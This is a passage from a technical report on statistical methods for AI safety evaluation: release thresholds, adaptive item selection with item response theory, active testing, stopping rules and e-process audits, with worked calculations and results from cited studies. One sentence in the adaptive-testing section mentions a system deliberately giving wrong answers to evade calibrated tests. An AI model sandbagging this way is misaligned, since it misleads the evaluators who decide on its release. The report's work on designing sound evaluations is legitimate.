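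Engineers have also developed a Bayesian criterion of this kind. *Experimental Design via Generalized Mean Objective Cost of Uncertainty* (2018) measures uncertainty by the value of perfect information and selects the experiment expected to leave the least uncertainty.

The worst-case method also has difficulty with chance. In the release example, an unsafe system has about a 0.25% chance of passing 597 trials without a failure. Because both safe and unsafe systems can produce a clean run, on a strict reading it can never certify anything, although the Bayesian calculation valued this plan at 0.75. Owhadi and colleagues call the treatment of random samples "a very delicate topic" and leave it to later work. The confidence limits in the table above are one way to deal with the problem, but the 95% level is not based on the losses. It would require only 299 clean trials for a tolerated rate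 of 1 in 100, which is too few to justify release in this example (own calculation).

Some of the same researchers have also criticised Bayesian inference. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) shows that two people with almost identical models can reach opposite conclusions from the same data, however much of it they have. This applies to continuous measurements when the evaluator has only limited information about how they arise. Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, as in a pass-or-fail trial, so the objection has little force against the release example, though it could matter for tests that produce continuous scores. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) adds that the brittleness holds more generally and doesn't seem to be mainly a result of the Bayesian method.

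The prior on the gap is a more serious weakness. If the evaluator's beliefs about the gap and the tested rate are independent, a clean run is equally likely whatever the gap is, so her beliefs about the gap won't change however many trials she runs. Even so, under both approaches, further trials of the same kind have no value once the tested rate is low enough, and the better next test is an experiment that measures the gap.

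### Methods that combine the two

Conservative Bayesian inference takes the worst case over all priors that fit the beliefs an assessor can defend. As the assessor specifies more of the prior, the results approach those of an ordinary Bayesian calculation, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

The worst-case prior also depends on the question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a limit on the failure rate may not be the one that gives the highest expected failure rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that using the worst case for one question to answer another gives answers that are too optimistic. The worst-case prior can also depend on the test results. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes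 that an assessor cannot adopt the most sceptical prior before seeing how the software behaves. This makes the method awkward for planning, because an evaluator needs a prior to predict a test's results and so estimate its value in advance.

Bajgiran, Batlle and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification of the 4th kind*, offer another compromise. They consider the worst-case approach robust but too conservative and poor at using data, and the Bayesian approach accurate but sensitive to the prior. Their method discards scenarios that make the observed result too improbable compared with the scenario that fits it best, then prepares for the worst case among the rest. If the cut-off is 5% of the result's probability under the best-fitting scenario, 321 clean trials leave failure rates of up to 0.93%. A cut-off of 1% leaves rates of up to 1.42% (own calculation). A lower cut-off gives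 more protection against being misled by a lucky run but leaves a wider range. No cut-off would narrow the range of possible gaps between test and use, though, because clean trials fit a large gap as well as a small one.

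## Choosing the next test item

After choosing a kind of test, an evaluator still has to choose the individual questions or tasks, which test designers call items. The calculations so far treated trials as interchangeable, but an item that nearly every system gets right usually gives less information than one that half of them fail. Psychometricians, who study how to measure human abilities, have long used this fact to shorten exams. AI researchers have adopted the idea to cut the cost of running benchmarks, and *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on the subject.

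### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory assigns each test taker an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b, on the same scale. Zero is usually the average ability of the people or systems that researchers used to set up the scale. The probability of a correct answer depends on the difference between ability and difficulty:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This is the logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S. A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, a system one point above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a system three points above it has a 95% chance.

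The number a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the curve rises. If it is high, systems with ability slightly below the item's difficulty usually fail and those slightly above it usually succeed. If it is close to zero, the result hardly depends on ability, which can mean the item is faulty. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) found in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* that many low-discrimination items in their benchmarks had wrong answer keys. The simplest version of the theory, the Rasch model, gives every item a discrimination of 1.

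Fisher information measures how much an item helps to pin down the ability:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

An item gives the most information when P, the probability that the system answers it correctly, is one half, because the outcome is then hardest to predict. If the answers are independent given the system's ability, the evaluator can add up the information from all the items. The standard error of the system's estimated ability is then roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total.

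Someone must first calibrate the items by estimating their difficulty and discrimination from the answers of many earlier systems. Hofmann and colleagues did this with the results of 102 language models.

### The adaptive loop

In an adaptive test, the evaluator chooses each item in the light of the previous answers:

1. Estimate the system's ability from the answers so far, or from a prior if there are none.
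2. Select the unused item with the most information at that estimate.
3. Put it to the system and grade the answer.
4. Update the estimate and return to step 2.

Suppose the evaluator uses the Rasch model, and her prior for the system's ability is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. She starts with an item of difficulty 0. If the system answers correctly, its most probable ability rises to 0.40, so she next picks an item of about that difficulty. A second correct answer would raise the estimate to 0.74, and a wrong one would lower it to 0.07 (own calculation). She repeats this until she runs out of items or meets a stopping rule.

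### Items for a threshold decision

Adaptive tests usually aim to measure ability precisely, whatever its level. An evaluator with a safety threshold needs to know only whether the system is above or below it, so precision matters most near the threshold.

Suppose a system's ability is close to the threshold of 3. Under the Rasch model, items of difficulty 3 provide 0.25 units of information each, so about 45 of them bring the standard error down to 0.3. The system would get 95% of items of difficulty 0 right, and each of these provides only 0.045 units, so the evaluator would need about 246 of them for the same precision (own calculation). Even with that precision, she could put the risk that the ability exceeds 3 below the 1 in 101 of the release example only if her estimate were at most about 2.3.

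The ordinary loop will select hard items if her item bank contains enough of them, because the estimate for such a system moves towards 3. The loop is less suited to the decision when the system's most probable ability is far from the threshold. Suppose the evaluator has the same losses as in the release example, and gives a weight of 0.8 to an ability of 0, which is safe, and 0.2 to an ability of 3, which is unsafe. The table shows the value to her of ten items of equal difficulty, out of a maximum of 0.8 (own calculation).

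| Difficulty of the ten items | Value for the decision |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.52 |

The ordinary loop would start with items of difficulty 0, which matches the most probable ability. Items of difficulty 1 or 2 are better because they distinguish better between the two candidate abilities. Items at the threshold are the worst of the four difficulties because even the dangerous system fails half of them, so a series of wrong answers is less reassuring. The evaluator should therefore consider both the likely ability and the threshold when choosing items. In this example, though, the ordinary loop loses less than a tenth of the attainable value. A bank with no items near the threshold can lose much more, as the 246 items show.

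Single items all have a decision value of zero here, so she can't use it to rank them. Under the Rasch model, a wrong answer to one item has a likelihood ratio of at least about 1/20, however easy the item is, and she needs a ratio of 1/25 or lower to release the system. She has to value items in blocks, as in the table, or use a substitute such as the expected reduction in her uncertainty about which side of the threshold the system is on.

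### Savings measured on language models

Hofmann and colleagues tested the loop on six language models and six benchmarks, using 61 to 94 versions of each model saved during its initial training. They measured how well a short test predicted a model's rank on a second benchmark of the same capability. With ten items chosen at random, the predicted rank was off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring random items by ability instead of percentage correct reduced the error to 14.1 places, and adaptive selection reduced it to 10.1. With 500 items, adaptive selection had little advantage over random selection, with an error of 8.3 places compared with 9.1. Adaptive selection also avoided faulty items. On the MMLU benchmark, a random set of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

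Those benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, with θ standing for a model's tendency to respond safely. They calibrated the items on some models, ranked ten others with a short test, and compared this ranking with the one from the full benchmark. The last two columns of the table give the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the rankings are identical.

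| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Using six items for AIR-Bench 2024 reduces the number of items by 99.9%. On HarmBench, random selection did as well as adaptive selection. On SafetyBench, random selection did much better, reaching a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items. This may be partly because SafetyBench had only 19 models to calibrate more than 11,000 items, although adaptive selection worked on WMDP with the same number of models.

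These savings apply only to ranking models. An evaluator can learn from six items which of ten models is probably the safest without learning whether any of them is safe enough to release. Six random items without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 39%, with 95% confidence (own calculation). Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed subsets, which are less useful for release decisions because they leave out items whose results barely varied between models. With so few models, those are the items on which all of them agreed. Such items can't help to rank the earlier models, but one that every earlier model handled safely could still expose a new model that doesn't.

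Reproducing the full score is closer to what a threshold requires. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers repeatedly ran a 519-question benchmark that took about three hours. The study used records of 574 runs over 52 days, with the first half for calibrating the questions and the second half for testing several shortcuts. The table gives the average error in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points.

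| Questions asked | Random | Fixed set spread over all difficulties | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |

With 75 questions or fewer, the adaptive test based on a single ability was less accurate than random selection. At 50 questions, its error was 6.46 points, compared with 4.41 for random selection. She and Lin nevertheless deployed the fixed set, because the agent's developers could run its questions in parallel and compare results on the same questions across runs. They did not examine how often a short test would lead to a different release decision than the full test. An average error of one point would rarely matter for a system ten points from the required score, but it could easily change the decision for a system half a point away.

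### Several abilities behind one score

The single-ability version assumes that one number explains all of a system's answers. Spagliardi and colleagues doubt this is true for safety, because a system may refuse direct requests for harmful help but still be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the system reads.

Assuming that a system has a single overall ability can hide a danger. Suppose a system has an ability of 4 in one skill and 0 in another, and the evaluator gives it equal numbers of items from each, all of difficulty 2. It gets 88% of the first kind right and 12% of the second, or half of them overall, so she estimates its ability as 2. That is below a threshold of 3, although the system is above the threshold in the first skill (own calculation). Giving it more items in the same proportions would make her more confident in the wrong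 estimate.

A model with several abilities can represent such a system, and it clearly helped She and Lin. But Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with one than with a single ability per benchmark. A model with more abilities requires estimating more quantities from the same answers, so it isn't necessarily better. If the threshold concerns one skill, it is safer to calibrate and score the items for that skill separately.

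### New dangers and new models

Calibration requires earlier systems that got some of the items right and some wrong. No such record exists for a danger that no system has yet posed. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no earlier model could solve all receive the same maximum difficulty. A more capable new model would quickly reach these items, and the test could not measure its ability any more precisely. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities are most interested in such models. They could estimate difficulties in other ways, for example from the time human experts need for each task, but they would then have to treat the difficulties as uncertain and include several versions of them in their ensemble.

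*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extends adaptive testing to tasks with graded scores, such as summaries and translations. The method used 2% of the items and agreed better with the full ranking than random selection did. But calibration takes resources up front, so the method produced a net saving only after about 70 model evaluations on the same dataset. A developer that tests every saved version of a model may reach that number quickly, but an outside evaluator who uses a secret set of tasks to test one system before its release probably won't.

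Even well-calibrated items can mislead if the new system's pattern of strengths differs from that of earlier systems. Some items that were hard for earlier systems might be easy for the new one. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination describe its effect on a particular group of models and are not fixed properties of the item. Ling and colleagues report that when models change a lot, methods based on past answers may lose their advantage and random sampling can remain competitive. A system that deliberately gives wrong answers also departs from the pattern seen in earlier systems.

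Some evidence is more encouraging. She and Lin applied their fixed set of questions to 299 runs of five other families of agents without recalibrating it. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, close to the 1.40 for the original agent and lower than the 1.86 for random selection. They still advise developers to recalibrate after major changes and to run the full benchmark occasionally as a check.

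### Tests with continuous settings

Some tests have settings that the evaluator can vary continuously, such as an attacker's computing budget or the length of a conversation. Finding the settings at which the failure rate stays below her limit is called level-set estimation.

Testing every combination of settings would take too long, so researchers usually fit a Gaussian process to the results they have. For each untested setting, this statistical model provides a prediction and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near settings that the evaluator has already tested and grows with distance, because the method assumes that similar settings give similar results. The probability that the true value at setting x is above the limit is then

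p(x) = Φ( (prediction − limit) ÷ standard deviation )

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the evaluator had to say which side of the limit the setting is on, her chance of being wrong would be p(x) or 1 − p(x), whichever is smaller.

A simple rule is to test next wherever the true failure rate is most likely to be on the other side of the limit from the prediction. Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 10%. One setting has a predicted rate of 8% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and another has a predicted rate of 13% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The chance of error is 2% at the first and 27% at the second, so the evaluator should test the second, even though its prediction is further from the limit (own calculation).

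Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, illustrate level-set estimation with a simulated pendulum that a controller keeps upright using a camera. They vary two settings, the sizes of the camera system's errors in measuring the pendulum's angle and speed. A run fails if the pendulum tilts by 45 degrees or more, and the failure rate must stay below 10%. To find the true safe region, they ran 10,000 simulations at each of 441 combinations of settings, or 4.4 million in all. With a Gaussian process, they found most of that region after 5,000 simulations. They counted a combination as safe only if the Gaussian process gave at least a 95% probability that its failure rate was below the limit, and they reported no unsafe combinations among those they accepted.

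### Stepwise uncertainty reduction

Testing the most uncertain setting ignores what the result would reveal about other settings. It can also lead the evaluator to spend tests on a setting that hardly ever occurs in use. Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2010), in *Sequential design of computer experiments*, address both problems with a method called stepwise uncertainty reduction. Its aim is to estimate the probability of failure when settings vary at random in use. A setting counts as a failure if a measured quantity exceeds a limit. One version works as follows:

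1. Test a few settings spread widely over the possible range, and fit a Gaussian process to the results.
2. Draw a large sample of settings, each as often as it occurs in use.
3. Take one of these settings as a candidate for the next test, and list about a dozen results it might give, weighted by their probability under the Gaussian process.
4. For each possible result, update the process as if the result were real. Then calculate the chance of error at every setting in the sample and average these chances.
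5. Average again over the possible results. This gives the uncertainty the evaluator should expect to have left after testing the candidate.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the other candidates, and run the test with the lowest expected uncertainty.
7. Update the process with the real result and choose the next test in the same way, until the budget runs out. The estimated probability of failure is the average of p(x) over the sample.

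The method has the same structure as the ensemble calculation for the value of a test, but uses remaining uncertainty instead of remaining loss. It plans only one test ahead, because finding the best sequence of more than a few tests takes too much computation.

Bect and colleagues began with 10 tests on a standard engineering problem with two settings and a failure probability of about 0.4%. One version of stepwise uncertainty reduction then needed an average of 16 more tests before its estimate stayed within 10% of the figure from a sample of 30,000. Choosing the combination of settings with the most uncertain outcome each time took 21. To come within 1%, the two rules needed 36.0 and 36.4 more tests, so the choice between them matters mainly when very few tests can be run. Both need far fewer tests than plain random sampling, which would take about 25,000 for a relative standard error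 of 10% (own calculation).

Two of the conditions behind these numbers rarely hold for AI systems. Bect and colleagues assumed that a test at a given setting always gives the same result, but an AI agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Katz and colleagues handled this noise by running a batch of simulations at each setting, which loses much of the saving. The method also assumes that similar settings produce similar behavior. That is plausible when the setting is a computing budget, but not when it is the wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that small changes in wording can have very large effects.

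### Active testing and its correction

If an evaluator wants to estimate the failure rate over a whole pool of tasks, picking the tasks most likely to go wrong will show her more failures, but her sample will no longer represent the pool. In active testing, she samples those tasks more often and then corrects her estimate for the oversampling.

Suppose the pool contains 100,000 tasks and the system would fail 1,000 of them, a rate of 1%. The evaluator considers 10,000 tasks suspicious. They contain 900 of the failures, and the other 90,000 tasks contain 100. She draws 500 tasks at random from each group and should expect about 46 failures in her 1,000 trials, or 4.6%, which is far too high. To correct this, she divides each failure by the probability that its task entered the sample:

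estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ number of tasks in the pool) × sum over observed failures of (1 ÷ probability of selection)

A suspicious task had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so a failure there counts as 20, while a failure in the other group, where the chance was 1 in 180, counts as 180. With these weights, the estimate averages exactly 1%. Its standard error is 0.18 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the whole pool. Random testing would therefore take almost three times as many tasks to match the precision of active testing. These and the following figures were calculated for this report. Importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues used to estimate rare failures, relies on the same correction.

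The correction also keeps the estimate right on average if the evaluator guessed wrong and the suspicious tasks fail no more often than the others. In that case, however, the standard error rises to 0.40 points, which is higher than for a plain random sample.

This protection requires every task to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. If she samples only suspicious tasks, no weighting can recover the failures among the rest. The adaptive loop has the same weakness, because it always picks the most informative item and the others have no chance at that step. The percentage of correct answers in an adaptive test is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on the full benchmark. She and Lin had to use their fitted model to predict results on the unasked questions, so any error in the model affected the estimated score.

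An evaluator can guard against a wrong calibration by reserving part of her budget for tasks drawn at random from the whole pool. These tasks give an unbiased estimate of the system's failure rate on the pool even if the calibration is wrong, and she can compare the results with the fitted model's predictions for them. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, the new system probably doesn't follow the response pattern the model was fitted to, and she should rely on the random tasks until she has recalibrated the items.

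## Deciding when to stop testing

An evaluator who chooses items one at a time can also decide after each answer whether to go on. She might stop because her estimate is precise, because she has reached a guarantee about how often she would pass an unsafe system, or because another trial would cost more than it is worth. These rules can end the same test at very different points. The table applies them to a clean run in the release example. (Figures in this section that are not credited to a source are own calculations.)

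| Rule for stopping | Clean trials needed | Probability unsafe at that point | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 97% credible interval for the failure rate is narrower than 5 percentage points | 68 | 11% | Hold back |
| A system that fails once in 100 tasks has at most a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 1.2% | Hold back |
| Another trial would cost more than it saves | 619 | 0.05% | Release |

A credible interval is a range that contains the true rate with a stated posterior probability, calculated here from a Beta(1, 1) prior. A run with no failures justifies release only if it has at least 321 trials, so an evaluator who stops after 68 or 299 has run trials that could not change her decision.

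Aiming for a precise estimate can also keep her testing too long. Suppose she tolerates a failure rate of 1%, and a system fails 3 of its first 20 tasks. A system with a 1% failure rate would fail at least 3 of 20 tasks only about once in 1,000 such tests, so she can hold this one back. If its failure rate is about 15%, she would need some 960 trials to narrow the interval to 5 percentage points, and the added precision would not affect her decision.

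*Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) gives an example using data on heart patients. Adding imaging and invasive tests to an exercise test made the predictions more accurate. But it reduced the loss from wrong decisions by only 0.008, at an assumed cost of 0.04, so it was better to stop after the exercise test.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise

Evaluators often repeat every item the same number of times, even when the answers settled much earlier. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents an alternative called optstop. This free tool comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that the tool is meant to avoid needless trials, which are expensive because some evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens (the units of text a model processes).

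The tool can stop repeating a single item, or stop testing a whole group of items, usually those for one model on one benchmark. In both cases, it stops when the credible interval is narrower than a target the evaluator has set. For groups, it uses a statistical model that lets items differ in difficulty but pools information across them.

A second rule, stabilisation, applies when reaching the target would take too many trials. The tool fits a line to the most recent interval widths and stops when the slope is close to zero. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so the curve always flattens, but four times as many trials would still halve the interval. AISI's description of this as the point where more data would add nothing is therefore too strong. When Pilditch tested the rule on synthetic data with relaxed settings, it cut 75–81% of the trials whether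 the target was 5 points or half a point. An evaluator who needs a certain precision for a decision should therefore check which rule ended the test, which optstop records.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three types of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 2,000 planned trials, with about 200 items repeated ten times each. The tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and writing. Pilditch ran every trial, then compared the full results with those available at the point where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a 0-to-1 scale. It would have saved 59–84% of trials with pass-or-fail scores and 93–97% with continuous scores, which carry more information per answer. Pilditch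 expects smaller savings from designs with fewer items or repetitions.

Early stopping is riskiest when successes are rare, since one success at a dangerous task may be what the evaluator is looking for. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. With the simple model used in the table, this would raise the number of clean trials needed from 68 to 348, just past the break-even point of the release example. But the factor of five doesn't depend on the losses, so if the loss from a wrong release were ten times as large, the break-even point would be 550 trials and the safeguard would still stop testing at 348.

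None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, because the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic data with a success rate of 0.65%. The tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7% without the safeguard, but continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8% with it. However, he had set the safeguard to switch on below 10% instead of the default 1%. With the default setting, it might not have switched on in time, because the 2.7% estimate was above 1%.

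The intervals are also less reliable than stated. In a simulation with pass-or-fail items, intervals that should have contained the true average rate 94% of the time did so 80% of the time when that rate was between 10% and 90%, and 78% of the time when it was 5% or 95%. They never contained it when it was exactly 0% or 100%. Pilditch attributes this to the limits of sparse data, but the model also restricts each item's rate to between 0.25% and 99.75%, so an interval for the average cannot reach 0% or 100%.

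An error of a fraction of a point seldom matters for a capability score, but it can matter for a safety threshold. At the two extremes, the tool's estimates were wrong by 0.7 percentage points on average, which is 70% of a 1% failure limit. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000, the tool's statistical model cannot represent an acceptable system, however many trials pass without a failure. Pilditch says that the tool guarantees the width of an interval but not its accuracy. It is a good way to save money on describing an AI model's performance, but a poor basis for certifying that a harm is rare.

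### Guarantees that survive repeated checking

Another weakness of an ordinary confidence limit is that it assumes the number of trials was fixed in advance. Suppose an evaluator will pass a system if it has no failures in 299 trials. If there is one failure, she extends the test to 473 trials and passes the system if there are no more. If there is a second, she extends it to 628 and passes the system if there is no third. Each of these plans, used alone, has at most a 5% chance of passing a system that fails once in 100 tasks. Used in turn, they have a 9.3% chance of passing it. With unlimited extensions, she would be certain to pass it eventually. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for all tests of this kind.

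Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, is a rule for deciding when to stop. The evaluator first chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one. After each trial, she divides the probability of the results so far at the acceptable rate by their probability at the unacceptable rate. She passes the system if this ratio rises to an upper limit, rejects it if the ratio falls to a lower limit, and otherwise continues testing. Limits of 19 and 1/19 keep the chances of wrongly passing and wrongly rejecting a system at about 5% each.

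If the two rates are 1 in 200 and 1 in 100, each clean trial multiplies the ratio by about 1.005 and each failure halves it. The test takes about 1,700 trials on average for an acceptable system and 1,400 for an unacceptable one, by Wald's approximations. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 3,100.

An e-process extends this idea to claims that cover many possible rates. It is a running measure of evidence against a claim, starting at 1 and never going below 0. If the claim is true, the e-process has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the evaluator stops, and by Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. She can check the results after every trial and stop for any reason without weakening that guarantee.

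In the simplest case, the claim is that the system fails in at least 1% of tasks. After each clean trial, she multiplies the measure by 1/0.99, and after a failure she sets it to 0. If the true failure rate is p, the measure changes on average by a factor of (1 − p)/0.99, which is at most 1 whenever p is at least 1%. So this is an e-process. After n clean trials it has reached

(1/0.99)^n, which is at least 20 when n ≥ ln 20 ÷ −ln 0.99 = 298.1

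and she can stop after 299.

The release example needs 321 clean trials because its prior and losses set the limit at 25 instead of 20. The evaluator can keep the e-process and use 25 as the limit. If a wrong release were 10,000 times as bad as a delay, the limit would be 2,500 and she would need 779 clean trials, while the conventional 5% guarantee would still need only 299.

Researchers often describe an e-process as a bettor's wealth. The evaluator above bets everything on each trial being clean, so a single failure leaves her with nothing to bet on later trials. That suits the release example, where a safe system never fails. If acceptable systems sometimes fail, she should bet more cautiously. For example, she could multiply her wealth by 0.998/0.99 after a clean trial and by 0.2 after a failure, which is the best bet if the true failure rate is 1 in 500. She would then need 373 clean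 trials to reach 20, and each failure would add about 200 more clean trials.

The choice of method can matter far more than this. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps sampling answers until a bound meant to hold at every sample size puts the failure rate below or above a limit. With a limit of 1% and a 5% chance of error, its formula requires about 32,300 clean trials, more than a hundred times as many as the simple e-process. It requires so many because it allows for as much random variation as a coin toss, and a rare failure varies much less.

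### Audits that adapt as they go

Zhou and colleagues use e-processes for audits in which the auditor searches for a system's weak spots and chooses each case based on earlier answers. They test two opposing claims. The first is that the system reaches a required accuracy in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of cases. The second is that the auditor's search will settle on a failing subgroup within a set number of cases. Strong evidence against the first claim shows that the system has a weak spot, while strong evidence against the second shows only that the system has passed this particular audit.

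The audit can find a weak spot at any time, but it can't usefully declare a pass before the budget is spent. Zhou and colleagues prove that a test that declared a pass earlier would be no more likely to pass a good system than a bad one. A pass from a weak auditor is also poor evidence. It would show that the whole system is sound only if the search were certain to eventually find any failing subgroup.

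The main experiment used 448 science questions and simulated answers. The required accuracy was 85%, and in the flawed versions accuracy in chemistry fell as low as 25–40%. An auditor that already knew about the weakness could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 answers. Auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan often passed the flawed systems. An adaptive auditor, which used the answers so far to decide where to look next, did better. In a second experiment, an AI system extracted social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

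Such small samples are enough because the weaknesses are large. A few tests can distinguish a subgroup in which the system is wrong more than half the time from one in which it should be wrong 15% of the time. But if a harm occurs in 1% of tasks, 20 answers without the harm are almost no evidence that it is absent, however cleverly the auditor chooses the tests.

*CELEUS* (2026) combines an error guarantee with a precision target. The evaluator has a large pool of questions whose answers are expensive to grade. A small, cheap model first estimates how likely the tested model is to get each question wrong. The evaluator then samples more often where that estimate seems unreliable, and corrects for the uneven sampling with the same kind of weights as in active testing. An e-process for each possible error rate rules out rates that the evidence contradicts, and the remaining rates form an interval.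 The evaluator stops testing when this interval is no more than 5 percentage points wide.

| Benchmark | Questions in the pool | Graded with a standard e-process | Graded with CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 |
| AG News (topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 |

The savings are 54–62%, but much of this comes from simply sampling evenly and never drawing the same question twice, which saved 37–46% on its own. In a synthetic test of the guarantee, intervals were supposed to miss the true value at most 5% of the time. CELEUS's intervals missed it 2.1% of the time. Those from an earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed it 16.1% of the time because Cer-Eval used the same answers both to group the questions and to calculate the interval.

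The size of the question pool limits how precise the method can be, which matters for safety tests. The pool is a sample of all the questions one might ask, and the interval has to allow for that. With the settings used for *CELEUS*, a pool of fewer than about 3,500 questions could not give an interval of 5 points, even if the evaluator graded every answer. All eight evaluation suites that Kaur examined are smaller than that.

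Adaptive sampling does not always help, either. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built similar intervals using the records of earlier models to predict which questions a new one would get right. On some of their synthetic datasets, choosing questions evenly at random narrowed the interval faster than their adaptive rules did. If a rule almost never selects some questions, the evaluator has to give any answer to one of them a very large weight. The evaluator must then bet cautiously throughout, so evidence builds up slowly.

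### What optional stopping does to a Bayesian conclusion

Optional stopping means using the results so far to decide when to stop testing. It invalidates an ordinary confidence limit, but it doesn't change a posterior probability. The likelihood ratio of 321 clean trials is the same whether the evaluator planned exactly 321 or stopped there because the results satisfied her.

Out of 1,000 systems that match her prior, 800 are safe and 200 are unsafe. About 8 of the unsafe ones will get through 321 trials without a failure, so about 1% of the 808 systems she releases are unsafe, which matches her posterior. Testing an unsafe system for longer is also unlikely to make it look safe. The evidence for safety in this example is also an e-process, so an unsafe system has at most a 1 in 25 chance of ever reaching the limit of 25. But she has to count every trial, because if she discarded each run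 that contained a failure and started again, any unsafe system would eventually pass.

The posterior is correct on average only if the prior is correct. If half of the systems were unsafe, about 4% of those released after 321 clean trials would be unsafe, but she would still believe the figure was 1%. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) adds the condition that the prior must not depend on when the test stops, which some standard default priors violate. The prior that optstop uses for single items also changes with the data. Pilditch acknowledges that the usual justification does not strictly cover this prior, but argues that its influence soon fades and that the more important decisions, about whole groups, use a fixed prior.

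A prior chosen for convenience can cause more trouble. Suppose an evaluator starts from Beta(1, 1) and passes a system as soon as the probability that its failure rate exceeds 1% drops below 5%. She could pass it after 298 clean trials, after 472 trials with one failure, or after 627 with two. This rule is nearly the same as the extended test described above, and a system that fails once in 100 tasks would pass about 9% of the time. If she were willing to keep testing forever, that system would always pass eventually. Her probabilities would be correct on average for systems whose failure rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the failure rates of real systems are rarely spread that way.

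*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) found the same weakness in simulations with default priors. For particular true values, the stated odds were somewhat wrong when the sample size was fixed and much more wrong under optional stopping. A Bayesian evaluator who believes her prior can therefore stop whenever she likes. If she has to convince a regulator who does not share it, she should also report an e-process, because its guarantee holds for every failure rate above the limit.

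### Stopping when testing no longer pays

Neither precision nor an error guarantee takes account of what a trial costs. A rule based on value has to compare stopping now with everything the evaluator could do later, and backward induction is the standard way to make that comparison. She starts from the last trial she could possibly run and works back to the first. At each point she calculates

lowest expected loss = the smallest of:
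- the expected loss from releasing the system now
- the expected loss from holding it back now
- the price of one more trial, plus the average of the lowest expected losses after its possible results

The last figure is always available because she has already worked out the later points. In the release example, no plan of more than 1,600 trials can be worth its cost, so she can start at 1,600. A single failure decides the question, so she needs to consider only runs without failures at each length.

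| Clean trials so far | Expected loss if she stops now | Expected loss if she continues, including the cost of further trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 (hold back) | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.92 (hold back) | 0.29 |
| 300 | 0.99 (hold back) | 0.21 |
| 400 | 0.45 (release) | 0.16 |
| 600 | 0.060 (release) | 0.059 |

The best rule is to hold the system back at the first failure and release it after 619 trials without one. The earlier plan ran 597 trials regardless of the results and had a net value of 0.45. The new rule can take longer, but it averages only 515 trials because testing ends as soon as a system fails, and its net value is 0.50. It also makes testing worthwhile when each trial costs up to about 0.0016, instead of 0.0013. The stopping rule therefore affects how much the test is worth before it is run, even though it doesn't change what a given set of results means.

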